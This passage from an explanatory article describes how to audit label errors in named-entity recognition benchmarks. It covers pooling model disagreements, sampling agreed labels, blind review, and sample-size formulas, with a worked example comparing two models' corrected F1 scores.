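Changes to the labeling rules can also be mistaken for corrections, because the published count of changed labels includes both. Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers had no shared definition of a hallucination and used their own, so some of the labels they overturned may have been right under the original instructions. Rücker and Akbik partly addressed this problem by publishing two sets of labels, from before and after they restored the original rule for adjectives such as "Italian". The tagger FLERT, retrained on each set, scored 96.78 and 96.98. The decision affected thousands of labels but moved the score by only 0.2 points, so a reader could not have detected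 the rule change from the scores.

### An audit that includes the agreements

An auditor can avoid most of these biases by working in this order:

1. Settle the guidelines before anyone sees a model's output, and record later rule changes separately from corrections of errors.
2. Run several models that learned the task in different ways, and pool every place where at least one of them differs from the gold labels.
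3. Add a random sample of the text on which all the models agree with the gold labels.
4. Shuffle the two groups together and have two people who did not build the models or the benchmark judge each case independently, without knowing which label came from where.
5. Estimate each model's score from both groups, with a confidence interval.
6. Rescore every model, and publish the old and new scores side by side.

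Pooling helps because models that learned differently tend to share different mistakes with the annotators. In the worked example, B exposes the 40 omissions that D shares, and D exposes the 30 wrong types that B shares, so together they expose all 80 errors. Real models' mistakes overlap more than this, especially if the models trained on the same labels, so the random sample is still necessary.

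The auditor should sample whole sentences rather than labels. A name that both the annotators and the models missed has no label to sample, so a sample of agreed labels could not reveal D's 40 omissions.

Blind review has the drawback of hiding the sources that helped Rücker and Akbik notice inconsistencies. An auditor could get the benefits of both blind and open review by running a blind round first, then an open round for consistency, and counting the second round's changes separately.

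The FDA recommends the same combination of checking every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements when evaluating medical tests. It warns that the usual formulas give biased results for such a sample. Each sampled agreement represents many unchecked ones, so the evaluator has to scale up the errors found among them.

Hawkins and colleagues worked out the estimates and their margins of error. In their invented example, a new test and an imperfect reference test divide 3,000 specimens into four groups, and a perfect third test checks 200 from each. The new test's sensitivity is 90% against the reference and 95.6% after correction, plus or minus 1.4 points. They calculate that the 800 checks give as precise an estimate as about 1,450 checks on specimens drawn without regard to the groups.

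### How many agreements to check

The number of checks depends on how common the auditor expects errors to be and how precise the estimate has to be. For an expected share p and a margin of d either way, with 95% confidence,

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Suppose an auditor expects 5% of the agreed labels to be wrong and wants to know the share to within two points. Then

n = 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 457

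For a share of 0.8 and the same margin, the formula gives 1,537. This is close to the 1,535 planned for in *Automated detection of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus with the MRSA CHROM imaging application*, which used a slightly different method.

If the benchmark is small, the sample covers much of it, so fewer than n checks are enough. With N agreed labels, the auditor needs n / (1 + (n − 1) / N) checks. Model B agrees with the original gold labels on 940 mentions, so the auditor needs to check 308 of them. B misses no names, so in this one case a sample of labels is enough. The 308 labels and the 70 disagreements make 378 cases to review out of 1,010.

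About ten of the 308 should turn out to be wrong, which implies about 31 among all 940, give or take 15. Each error wrongly credits B with a match and denies one to A. B's estimated F1 therefore falls from 98.0% to about 95% (range about 93.4% to 96.5%), while A's rises from 97.0% to about 100% (at least 98.5%). The ranges don't overlap, so the auditor can say with some confidence that A is the better model. An audit of B's disagreements alone could not have shown this.

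Correcting only the ten labels and rescoring the models on the new file would give A 98.0% and B 97.0%. These scores rank the models correctly but badly understate the gap between them, because about 20 shared errors would still be in the file. The auditor should publish the estimate as the score and say that the file is only partly corrected.

The real margin is wider than the formula suggests because label errors often come in clusters. An annotator might, for example, give every team in a table the wrong entity type. Ten errors from three tables are therefore weaker evidence than ten from ten articles. To account for this, the auditor can calculate the interval by repeatedly redrawing whole articles from the sample, and should probably check more text than the formula requires.

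The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are right. The FDA accepts estimates of this kind only if the third test is the best available method, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say researchers still need to establish whether sampling the agreements removes enough of the bias. For names, the best available method is careful people following written guidelines, and they will disagree on some cases. An auditor should publish how often the two reviewers agreed before discussion, and could also give each model's score under both readings of any unresolved cases.

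If people cannot read a large enough sample, a language model could judge the rest, provided that the auditor measures the model's bias on cases people have also judged and corrects for it, as ToMMeR's developers did. Rescoring takes little effort by comparison, as long as the auditor has kept the output of every model being scored.
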